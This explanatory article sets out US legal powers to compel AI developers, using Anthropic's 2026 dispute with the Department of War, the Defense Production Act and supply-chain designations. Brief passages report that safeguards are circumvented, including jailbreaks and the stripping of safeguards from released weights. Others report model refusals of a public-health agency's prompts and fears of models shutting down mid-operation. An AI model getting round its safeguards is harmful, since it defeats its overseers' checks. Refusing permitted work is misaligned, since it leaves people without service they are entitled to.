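# Legal authority of governments to compel AI developers to alter or hand over models

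## What a government can demand of an AI developer

Governments have many legal powers to compel private companies to act, and several could apply to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Depending on the country and the law, an official or a judge might order a developer to serve the state before its other customers, lift its restrictions on use, retrain a model to behave differently, or hand over the trained model itself. Legislatures wrote most of these laws with factories, telephone networks and military suppliers in mind, and few courts have yet applied them to AI.

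The best-documented dispute dates from early 2026. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, was already using Claude, a model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, and wanted a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. It refused, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In one of those cases, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusually concrete terms how a commercial model reaches a government and who can change it afterwards.

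### The model and its safeguards

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a program runs the model on huge amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, many times over. Retraining adjusts the numbers again to change how the model behaves, for example what it refuses to do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run and retrain the model, so developers guard the file closely. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights, according to Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*.

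Around and inside the model sit its safeguards, meaning everything that limits what it does for its users. The California court described three layers in the commercial version of Claude:

1. Training. Anthropic uses "alignment" techniques to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The effects, including refusals, are part of the weights.
2. Real-time detection. Separate safeguards watch for activity that Anthropic considers harmful and in some instances intervene.
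3. The usage policy. Customers agree by contract not to use Claude for certain purposes.

Developers commonly combine safeguards at several stages in this way so that one failure does less damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In tests, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. For legal purposes, the important point is that each layer sits in a different place and is removed differently. A lawyer can delete a contract term and an engineer can switch off a filter, but removing a trained refusal requires more training.

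The Department of War mostly used Claude Gov, a separate version that Anthropic built for national security customers. Its detection layer was much more limited. It recorded risk scores for users' prompts but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always kept the two prohibitions at the center of the dispute. The court found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Department used the model. If an official had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had to learn of it indirectly and then rely on its contractual rights.

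The court also recorded as undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy running on the Department's systems, and it changes Claude's behavior there only by training a replacement model. But in September 2026 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government on a related measure under a different law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because a developer that has no control over a delivered copy may still have a great deal of control over the next version, and a customer who needs that version depends on the developer for it.

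### Seven demands, in rising order

A government might make seven types of demand on an AI developer: information and test access, priority service, the same model without contract limits, the model without filters, a retrained model, a copy of the weights, and control of the company. These differ in how much work the developer must do and in what the government can do by itself once the developer has complied.

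**Information and test access.** A government can demand that a developer answer questions about a model, hand over test results, or let officials try the model before release. The government then knows what the model can do and can plan around it, but it cannot keep using the model if the developer closes its account. Much of this already happens by agreement. Before any new Claude model goes into operational use, the Department and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, before anyone outside the company could use it. The legal power to demand access matters mainly when a developer refuses, or when officials want to see something it would rather keep private.

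**Priority service.** The developer fills the government's orders first, so other customers wait when computing capacity is short. The model, its safeguards and its contract terms don't change. The government gets more service, and gets it sooner, but remains just as dependent on the developer.

**The same model without contract limits.** This was the demand in 2026. The developer removes clauses from its usage policy and does not have to change the model. For Claude Gov, this would have changed little technically, because the software was not enforcing those clauses. The state gains the freedom to act without breaching a contract or asking permission. That freedom mattered to the Department. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red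 lines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits partly on the ground that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If Amodei is right, deleting the clause would not make Claude more reliable. Deleting it also would not remove any refusals that training has put into the weights.

**The model without filters.** A government can demand that the developer turn off its detection software for government users or supply a version that bypasses it. This takes engineering work but does not change the weights. Officials can then send requests that the filters would have blocked, and if the filters also reported to the developer, they can do so unobserved. An agency might want this for ordinary reasons. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its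 partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Claude Gov already met most of this demand, because its monitor could not intervene.

**A retrained model.** Retraining requires the developer to assign researchers and computers to produce new weights, and someone has to decide what the model should learn and check that it has learned it. The state then has a model that will do what the previous one declined to do, for as long as it has access to that model. Militaries have an obvious interest in this. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. But the state must trust an unwilling developer to do the retraining properly. Government lawyers in California said they feared that Anthropic could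 "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The court there saw no evidence that it would, but a government with that fear would have little reason to trust a model that the same company had retrained under protest.

Handing over **a copy of the weights** is much less work for the developer than retraining the model, since it only has to copy a file and perhaps supply the code to run it. Officials can then run the model on their own computers without filters or a usage policy, and with competent engineers they can retrain it themselves. People can already strip safeguards from openly released models this way, and no developer can recall a copy once it is out. Installing a model on a government network gives the state less control. The developer can no longer see or stop its use, but officials don't necessarily get the right or the practical means to extract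 the weights and alter them. The main limit of having a copy is that it becomes outdated, and a state without the researchers, data and computers to improve it will ask for the successor within a year or two.

A government can demand control of the company, with owners and managers handing their decisions to an official or someone else the government appoints. The state can then direct everything described above and decide how future models are developed. It no longer needs the developer's consent, because it now makes the developer's decisions, but it still needs the staff, who can resign.

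The ranking follows how much control the developer loses, and ranking by effort would give a different order. Retraining may take a team months, while copying the weights may take an afternoon. The distinction matters because laws tend to let a government either direct services, which fits retraining more naturally, or take property, which fits handing over the weights more naturally.

A government can also use any of these demands to tighten a model's limits. It could order a developer to train in more refusals, or use test access to hold back a release. In June 2026, less than four months after pushing Anthropic to loosen its limits for the military, the Trump administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. Mike Masnick wrote on the technology site Techdirt that the controls were triggered by a jailbreak,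 a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

### Five questions to ask of any power

The label on a law says little about how far it reaches. Five questions get closer:

1. Who may use it? A president, a minister, a regulator and a judge face different checks.
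2. What must they first find? Some powers require an emergency, others only a written determination. Under one US supply chain law, for instance, the secretary must conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
3. What can it order? A power to demand records may not stretch to demanding work.
4. What does refusal cost, and is the order secret? The price may be a fine, prison or lost business. A secrecy rule can also keep the developer from telling customers, or the public, that an order exists.
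5. How can the developer challenge it? The answer includes which court hears the case, and whether the developer must comply in the meantime.

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. An *executive order* is a formal written instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, and it cannot repeal a statute. For example, the Department of War has two names, "Department of Defense" from a 1949 statute and "Department of War" from a 2025 executive order.

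*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful, which is narrower than deciding the merits afresh. Someone challenging a US agency's action usually has to show that the agency broke the law or acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring an important part of the problem or giving reasons that contradict its own evidence. Judges mostly work from the file the agency compiled, although they may look further on constitutional claims.

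An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction keeps the existing situation in place while the case continues. Judge Rita Lin issued one for Anthropic on March 26, 2026, and delayed its effect for seven days to let the government appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The injunction blocked the measures against the company but did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. A court may also decline to intervene early. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate measure before it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the dangers of having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department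 of War*.

### Why a threat may be enough

Courts review what officials have done, and a threat may leave them little to review because officials can make one without issuing findings, compiling a record or citing a law. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth did cite two powers. One was a supply chain risk designation, which would shut Anthropic out of covered defense work. The other was the Defense Production Act, the main US law for directing industry in the name of national defense, which he presented as a way to compel service without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump posted that Anthropic must be helpful while agencies phased out its products, or face the "Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences", but he cited no statute.

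Timing also favors the official making the threat. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth. It got a preliminary injunction a month after the meeting and a final ruling from the California court after six months. The D.C. Circuit case was still pending in November because Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear it. In the meantime, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court also recorded Anthropic's estimate that the full set of measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

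Despite the threat, Anthropic did not give the Department the contract term it wanted. The threat may have a larger effect on other companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Bot Mutiny reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's terms and risking a designation. That supplier would also face an existing appeals court ruling in the government's favor.

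## Compulsory orders under the US Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act was the only one of the two laws Hegseth cited on February 24, 2026, that could have forced Anthropic to keep working for the government. His demand went back to a strategy memorandum he issued in January, which gave the Department of War 180 days to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. The Department had earlier signed a contract with Anthropic on narrower terms. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. The deadline passed without an agreement, and the administration began shutting Anthropic out of government work instead. It never issued an order under the Act, so no court has had to decide whether one would have been lawful.

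The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act authorizes an order depends on what the order requires. An order to give the military priority access to Claude would be routine. An order to delete Anthropic's usage limits would be open to dispute, and an order to retrain the model would be harder still to defend. Most of the argument concerns one long sentence that Congress first wrote in 1950.

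### What Title I allows

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes the three of its original seven titles that remain in force. Title I lets the government compel companies, Title III lets it support them financially through loans, guarantees and purchases, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. The expired titles include one on requisitioning private property.

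The power to compel is in the opening subsection of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, section 4511 of title 50. It lets the president require a company to perform defense contracts before any others. A company could avoid that rule by declining the contract, so the next clause lets the president require "acceptance and performance" from anyone the president finds capable of doing the work. The last clause, on allocation, lets the president decide who gets which materials, services and facilities, and how much of them, "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate.

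Officials have used these powers unevenly. Defense buyers routinely use the priority power, including for software. The government used allocation most during the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces on whose work Rozenshtein draws, compared the allocation provision's wording to language that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". According to Baker, officials have rarely used allocation since the 1950s. The exception was the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

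The threshold for using any of these powers is low. The president must consider the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the armed forces. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes this widening definition for turning a wartime statute into a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. An AI model that the military already uses for intelligence analysis would fall within even a narrow definition.

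The priority and acceptance powers have one firm exception, for "contracts of employment". An order could therefore bind Anthropic but could not stop its researchers from resigning.

### How far the scarcity test reaches

Title I of the Act does not appear to be limited to shortages, though summaries can give that impression. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), for instance, states that the president must find a material scarce and critical before using Title I powers. Such a requirement would be a large obstacle to an order against an AI developer, because a finished model can be copied at almost no cost.

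The scarcity test in subsection (b) applies only when the president uses Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A department that orders Claude for its own analysts is not controlling how everyone else obtains it, so it needs neither finding.

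The section's history supports this reading. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but largely withdrew them from the civilian market, leaving subsection (b) as the exception for severe shortages. In 1975 it added subsection (c), a separate power over energy supplies with its own scarcity test, which expressly covers orders for "priority performance". Congress evidently knew how to attach a scarcity test to priority orders, but it attached none to ordinary defense orders.

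In 1991 Congress added "services" to what the president can allocate under subsection (a), but the scarcity test in subsection (b) still refers only to "material". The Act defines materials broadly enough to include products and some technical information, so a copy of a model might be covered by the test. Access to a model running on the developer's computers looks much more like a service. If a court agreed, the president might be able to ration that access among civilian customers without finding that anything was scarce.

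Even where the test applies, a president can meet it quickly. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Five days later, he issued an executive order that took one sentence to find that protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources met the criteria in subsection (b), and that allowed the health secretary to add other items. For AI, an official who wanted to decide which civilian customers could use a model would probably start with a scarcity finding for computing capacity, which developers regularly run short of.

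### Rated orders

Departments usually issue these orders on the president's behalf. Executive Order 13603 divides the Title I powers among them by type of resource. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services handles health resources, and the Department of Commerce handles most industrial goods and services, which would include AI. Commerce's rules for using these powers are the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, Part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce has delegated authority to the Department of War to place orders under those rules. Anything beyond that, such as an allocation order, would require Commerce to act. This limits the Department of War only modestly, because both secretaries answer to the same president.

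An order under this system is called a rated order because it carries one of two priority ratings. A company must schedule an order rated "DO" ahead of its commercial work if it could not otherwise deliver on time, and an order rated "DX" ahead of both DO orders and commercial work. According to a guide from NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors, the vast majority of the Department's contracts carry a DO rating and very few programs qualify for DX. Compulsion under the Act is therefore usually a standard clause in a contract that the supplier signed willingly.

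The company has to reply in writing, normally within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. Once it accepts, it must pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. If Anthropic had to rent more computers to serve the Department, it would place a rated order with its cloud provider, and the provider would have to put that work ahead of its other customers' work.

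Acceptance is compulsory by default, but section 700.13 of the rules lists several cases in which a company may refuse. Three of them could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the seller's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold it in the past two years.

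The third ground might protect a model that a developer has trained for internal research and never released, at least until the developer sells access to it. It would not have helped with Claude. All three grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so an official who dislikes a refusal can ask Commerce to remove the ground for it, although Commerce cannot give itself powers that the statute does not contain.

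A company must also turn down a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It must not discriminate against rated orders by charging more or imposing different terms than it would for comparable customers. A developer that wrote harsher restrictions into its military contracts than into similar civilian ones would have trouble defending them.

### What refusal costs, and what compliance protects against

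Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a large AI developer, but the risk of prison could deter the executive who signs the refusal. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. A company that still refused would be in contempt of court, and a judge could increase the penalties until it complied.

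For these reasons open defiance is unlikely. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, an emergency order a judge can sometimes grant within days. Complying avoids prosecution, but the government may get what it wants before the judge rules. A few days of priority service are easy to undo, but if the company has to delete contract terms, the military can use the model in the prohibited ways in the meantime, and no later ruling will reverse that use.

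Under section 4557 of title 50, no one is liable for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, if a rated order forces a developer to slow down its service to a hospital chain that has paid for guaranteed capacity, the hospital chain cannot collect damages for the breach.

Courts have settled some questions about when the Act protects companies from liability. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that informal government requests for priority, as well as formal orders, could excuse McDonnell Douglas's late aircraft deliveries to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. The ruling suggests that an AI developer that yields to government pressure before receiving a formal order may still have a defense against its other customers. In 1996, however, the Supreme Court held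 that the Act gives a company immunity from liability but no right to reimbursement if it pays anyway. Hercules, one of the companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military, had contributed to a settlement with veterans and asked the government to repay it.

The shield removes one of the better commercial reasons for resisting an order, but it doesn't address a developer's objections to how the government will use the model.

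### The gentler power to demand information

Before 2026, the best-known use of the Act on AI developers was under Title VII rather than Title I. Title VII lets the president require reports and records from companies and inspect their books and premises. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that power to make companies training the most powerful models tell the government about their training activities and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies also had to disclose who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, but they did not have to hand them over. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

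A reporting duty does not change a developer's product or restrict its customers, but Republicans still attacked this one as "overreach". Rozenshtein finds it ironic that a Republican administration then threatened to use Title I, which is far more coercive. Because an administration has already applied the Act to AI, a developer will also find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the precedent gives a court little guidance on whether officials can rewrite a contract or order a new model. The limits of Title I itself are more useful for answering those questions.

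### One customer, three orders

If the Department had sent Anthropic a formal order in late February 2026 instead of using the supply chain laws, it could have asked for priority access to Claude, Claude without the usage limits, or a retrained Claude.

In a **priority access** order, the Department orders the same Claude it already uses, on the existing terms, with a DO rating and a delivery date. Anthropic supplies the product, so it has no ground for refusal. It serves the Department first, and its other customers wait if computing capacity runs out. Rozenshtein treats this authority as well established. It would not have helped Hegseth, because his complaint was not about slow service.

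The Department wanted Claude without usage limits. Rozenshtein thinks the case depends on whether that would be an existing product or a new one.

The government would argue that the product stays the same because only the contract changes, not the weights or capabilities. The California court's later finding that Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was purely contractual, with no technical enforcement, would support this argument. If the software is identical with and without the two clauses, it is hard to say that removing them creates a different product.

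Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells. It does not offer any customer a Claude that may be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, so on this view the Department is ordering something that Anthropic does not supply. Even if the product is the same with or without the restrictions, Anthropic could argue more simply that the two prohibitions are regularly established terms of sale, and that a buyer who rejects them has given the seller a reason to refuse. The Department could answer that Anthropic's terms were plainly negotiable, because it had already loosened its policy for national security customers. But Anthropic had never negotiated away these two prohibitions, which weakens that answer.

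If a priority order failed, the government could try an allocation order. The allocation clause's phrase "upon such conditions" is broad, and officials could say that they are allocating Claude on the condition that the usage limits do not apply. Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but suspects that the breadth of the clause favors the government.

That may give the clause too much weight. Under the policy in Commerce's own rules, officials should use allocation only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy, and they should spread the burden fairly among suppliers. In February 2026 the Department had enough supply of Claude and wanted a single company's permission to use it differently. Commerce could rewrite the rules, but until it did, an allocation order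 against Anthropic would have conflicted with them, and judges tend to hold agencies to their own regulations.

A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, because its weights would not exist until Anthropic trained them. The central question is then whether Title I lets the government force a company to make a product it does not already make.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the position that the Act can compel companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The statutory text supports Baker's reading, because the power to compel acceptance exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority". This suggests that Congress wanted to stop companies from evading the priority requirement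 and was not considering forcing them into new lines of business. Commerce's rule allowing companies to refuse orders for items they do not supply also supports Baker's reading.

The government also has a textual argument. The Act defines services to include work on the development of a "critical technology item", and officials could describe retraining as such work. They could add that Anthropic already built Claude Gov for national security customers, which would make it hard for the company to claim that it does not perform custom training. Anthropic would have to argue more narrowly that it has never trained a model to do what its own policy forbids. It is unclear whether a court would define the service that narrowly.

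A court would probably be uneasy about ordering a company to retrain a model. In 2016 a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though under a much weaker statute than the Defense Production Act, and an order to retrain would also raise free-speech objections. A rated order needs a delivery date, but retraining is research, so nobody can confidently schedule its results. Anthropic could lawfully answer that the earliest date it can offer is months away. If the researchers who know how to do the work resigned, it might argue that it was no longer "capable" of performing the contract, which the statute requires. A department that wanted an unrestricted model would have to weigh these obstacles against buying one from a competitor. By the time of the February meeting, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon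 Musk's xAI had done so for classified work.

### The major questions doctrine

If a case reached the courts, Anthropic would probably invoke the major questions doctrine. This doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. It looks like a natural defense because the allocation clause is very open-ended.

The Supreme Court ruled on a similar claim four days before Hegseth met Amodei. President Trump had imposed sweeping tariffs under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports during a national emergency. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as a sign that courts are skeptical of claims that ambiguous text grants vast powers.

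The vote gives that argument limited support, because only three justices, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. The three dissenters thought it did not apply in a case about foreign affairs, and they might well take a similar view of a national defense statute. A developer challenging an order under the Act therefore could not count on five justices to apply the doctrine.

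A developer challenging an order might not need the major questions doctrine, since the three justices who left it aside in the tariff case still ruled against the president, and Baker's reading of Title I also rests on ordinary interpretation. The greater difficulty for a developer is that the Defense Production Act is much more explicit than the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law in the tariff case, which did not mention tariffs. Title I mentions compulsory contracts, and Congress passed it to let presidents direct industry. The government can also argue that an order to one company is very different from a tax on most of the country's imports. That argument is good for an order about contract terms, but weaker if the government claims a general power to decide how AI models are trained, because that power would extend to every developer in the country.

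The outcome probably depends on how far a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product. A demand close to that is hard to challenge under any method of interpretation, but the further officials go beyond it, the more they must rely on the statute's vaguest words.

### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has also let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the 2025 lapse, Congress revived the Act until January 30, 2026, and then extended it until September 30 of that year in the annual defense bill.

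The latest extension is even shorter, moving the expiry date to December 11, 2026. It is a one-sentence section in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August 2 draft written as part of a stopgap funding package. President Trump signed the package on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The funding expires on the same day as the Act. On November 30, Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress had not yet passed a replacement. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Extending the funding would not extend the Act unless Congress included another clause like the one from August.

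A lapse would end the president's power to issue new Title I orders for national defense. However, a separate law preserves the energy power in subsection (c), and some older military procurement statutes contain their own compulsory-order powers. The liability shield has no expiry date, so a developer that had already complied with an order would keep its protection.

The Act's expiry date gives limited protection to a company threatened with an order. Apart from the gap in 1990 and 1991, Congress has let the Act lapse only briefly in recent decades, so an official can wait for it to be renewed. But the short renewals give Congress regular chances to change the law, and a bill to do so is ready.

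### Would a declared emergency restrain a president?

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would allow the president to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under that limit, Hegseth would have needed a presidential declaration before threatening to use Title I against Anthropic.

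The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered in June as an addition to the annual defense bill, puts the emergency condition in subsection (b), next to the scarcity test. The condition therefore seems to limit only what the scarcity test limits, which is control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Neither an ordinary rated order for the Department's own use nor an order to supply Claude without usage limits would require an emergency.

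If a court adopted the broader reading, or Congress redrafted the bill to match it, the president would have to declare an emergency, which is not difficult. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "emergency", and Congress can end one only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In the tariff case, the justices considered what the statute allowed the president to do in an emergency, not whether the emergency was real. A president who declared an emergency over, say, foreign advances in military AI could therefore expect judges to let the declaration stand.

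The requirement would still have some value. The order would have to "address" the emergency, so government lawyers would need to explain how deleting two clauses from a contract does that. The president would also have to act publicly and personally, which would make a private threat from a cabinet secretary less credible. These steps would hinder an official acting in haste, but a determined president could complete them quickly.

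Some of the bill's other changes would tighten the law a little. It would delete the words "or appropriate" from subsection (a), so an order would have to be necessary for national defense. The president would still decide what is necessary. Control over civilian distribution would be limited to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The government would also have to give preference to ordinary commercial software when buying with money appropriated under the Act, though it could buy other software if no commercial product met its requirements.

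Other provisions would leave an AI developer worse off. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. More importantly, departments with Title I powers could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If AI counts as a critical technology, they could waive section 700.13, which lets a company insist on its usual terms of sale or refuse an order for a product it does not make.

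## Exclusion from US government contracts as a means of pressure

A government that cannot order a developer to change its model can refuse to buy the model until the developer changes it. It can also punish a refusal by cutting the company off from other agencies and from private firms that want government work. US law treats a buying decision and a punishment differently. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognized the government's broad freedom to choose its suppliers. But in a 1996 case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Court held that the First Amendment also protects government contractors. Officials who drop a contractor for speaking on a public matter must show that the government's interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak. The two cases Anthropic brought in 2026 were largely about whether the administration had made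 a buying decision or imposed a punishment.

### Conditions set by a customer

In July 2025, well before the dispute, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

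These conditions concern the model's behavior, so a developer might have to retrain a model to win a federal contract. The order softens them somewhat, since vendors can meet part of the neutrality standard by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems. A developer can also decline federal work, but one that takes it may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate federal version.

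The "any lawful use" clause comes from Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, in the section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The clause concerns what the military may do with a model, and a developer can accept it without changing the model. It leaves the limits on military AI to Congress, the courts and the Department of War itself. Anthropic objected that Congress had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind, so some forms of mass surveillance of Americans might be lawful.

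In the case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that the Department may choose its own AI vendor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. If the Department had only ended its agreement with Anthropic, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, the company would have had little to sue over.

### The ban, the boycott and the designations

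At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In his Truth Social post, he allowed six months for agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, and said the government would not do business with the company again.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer's accountants from using Claude to check invoices. Anthropic would have to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

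Many agencies complied at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and State Department staff received internal instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause any work that used it.

The Department of War wrote its justification after the announcement. Under Secretary Michael's four-page memorandum bears the date March 2, the next business day. According to Michael, the dispute had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat". The memorandum gave several reasons:

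- Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for a role in approving operations.
- It had used the negotiations for publicity and become hostile in the press.
- Its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. On March 5, the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defense companies. CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received such a designation before.

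### The two supply chain statutes

The Department relied on two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 out of concern that the global market in information technology left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, described it as rarely used.

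| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense | The head of an agency |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise "subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage covered information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
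| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, plus a list of the types of procurement action the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Scope | National security systems and the technology that goes into them | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
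| Reviewing court | A federal district court, under the general law on agency action | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Section 3252 requires internal checks to compensate for the lack of notice. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees what milder measures the Department considered and why they would not work. The Department's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

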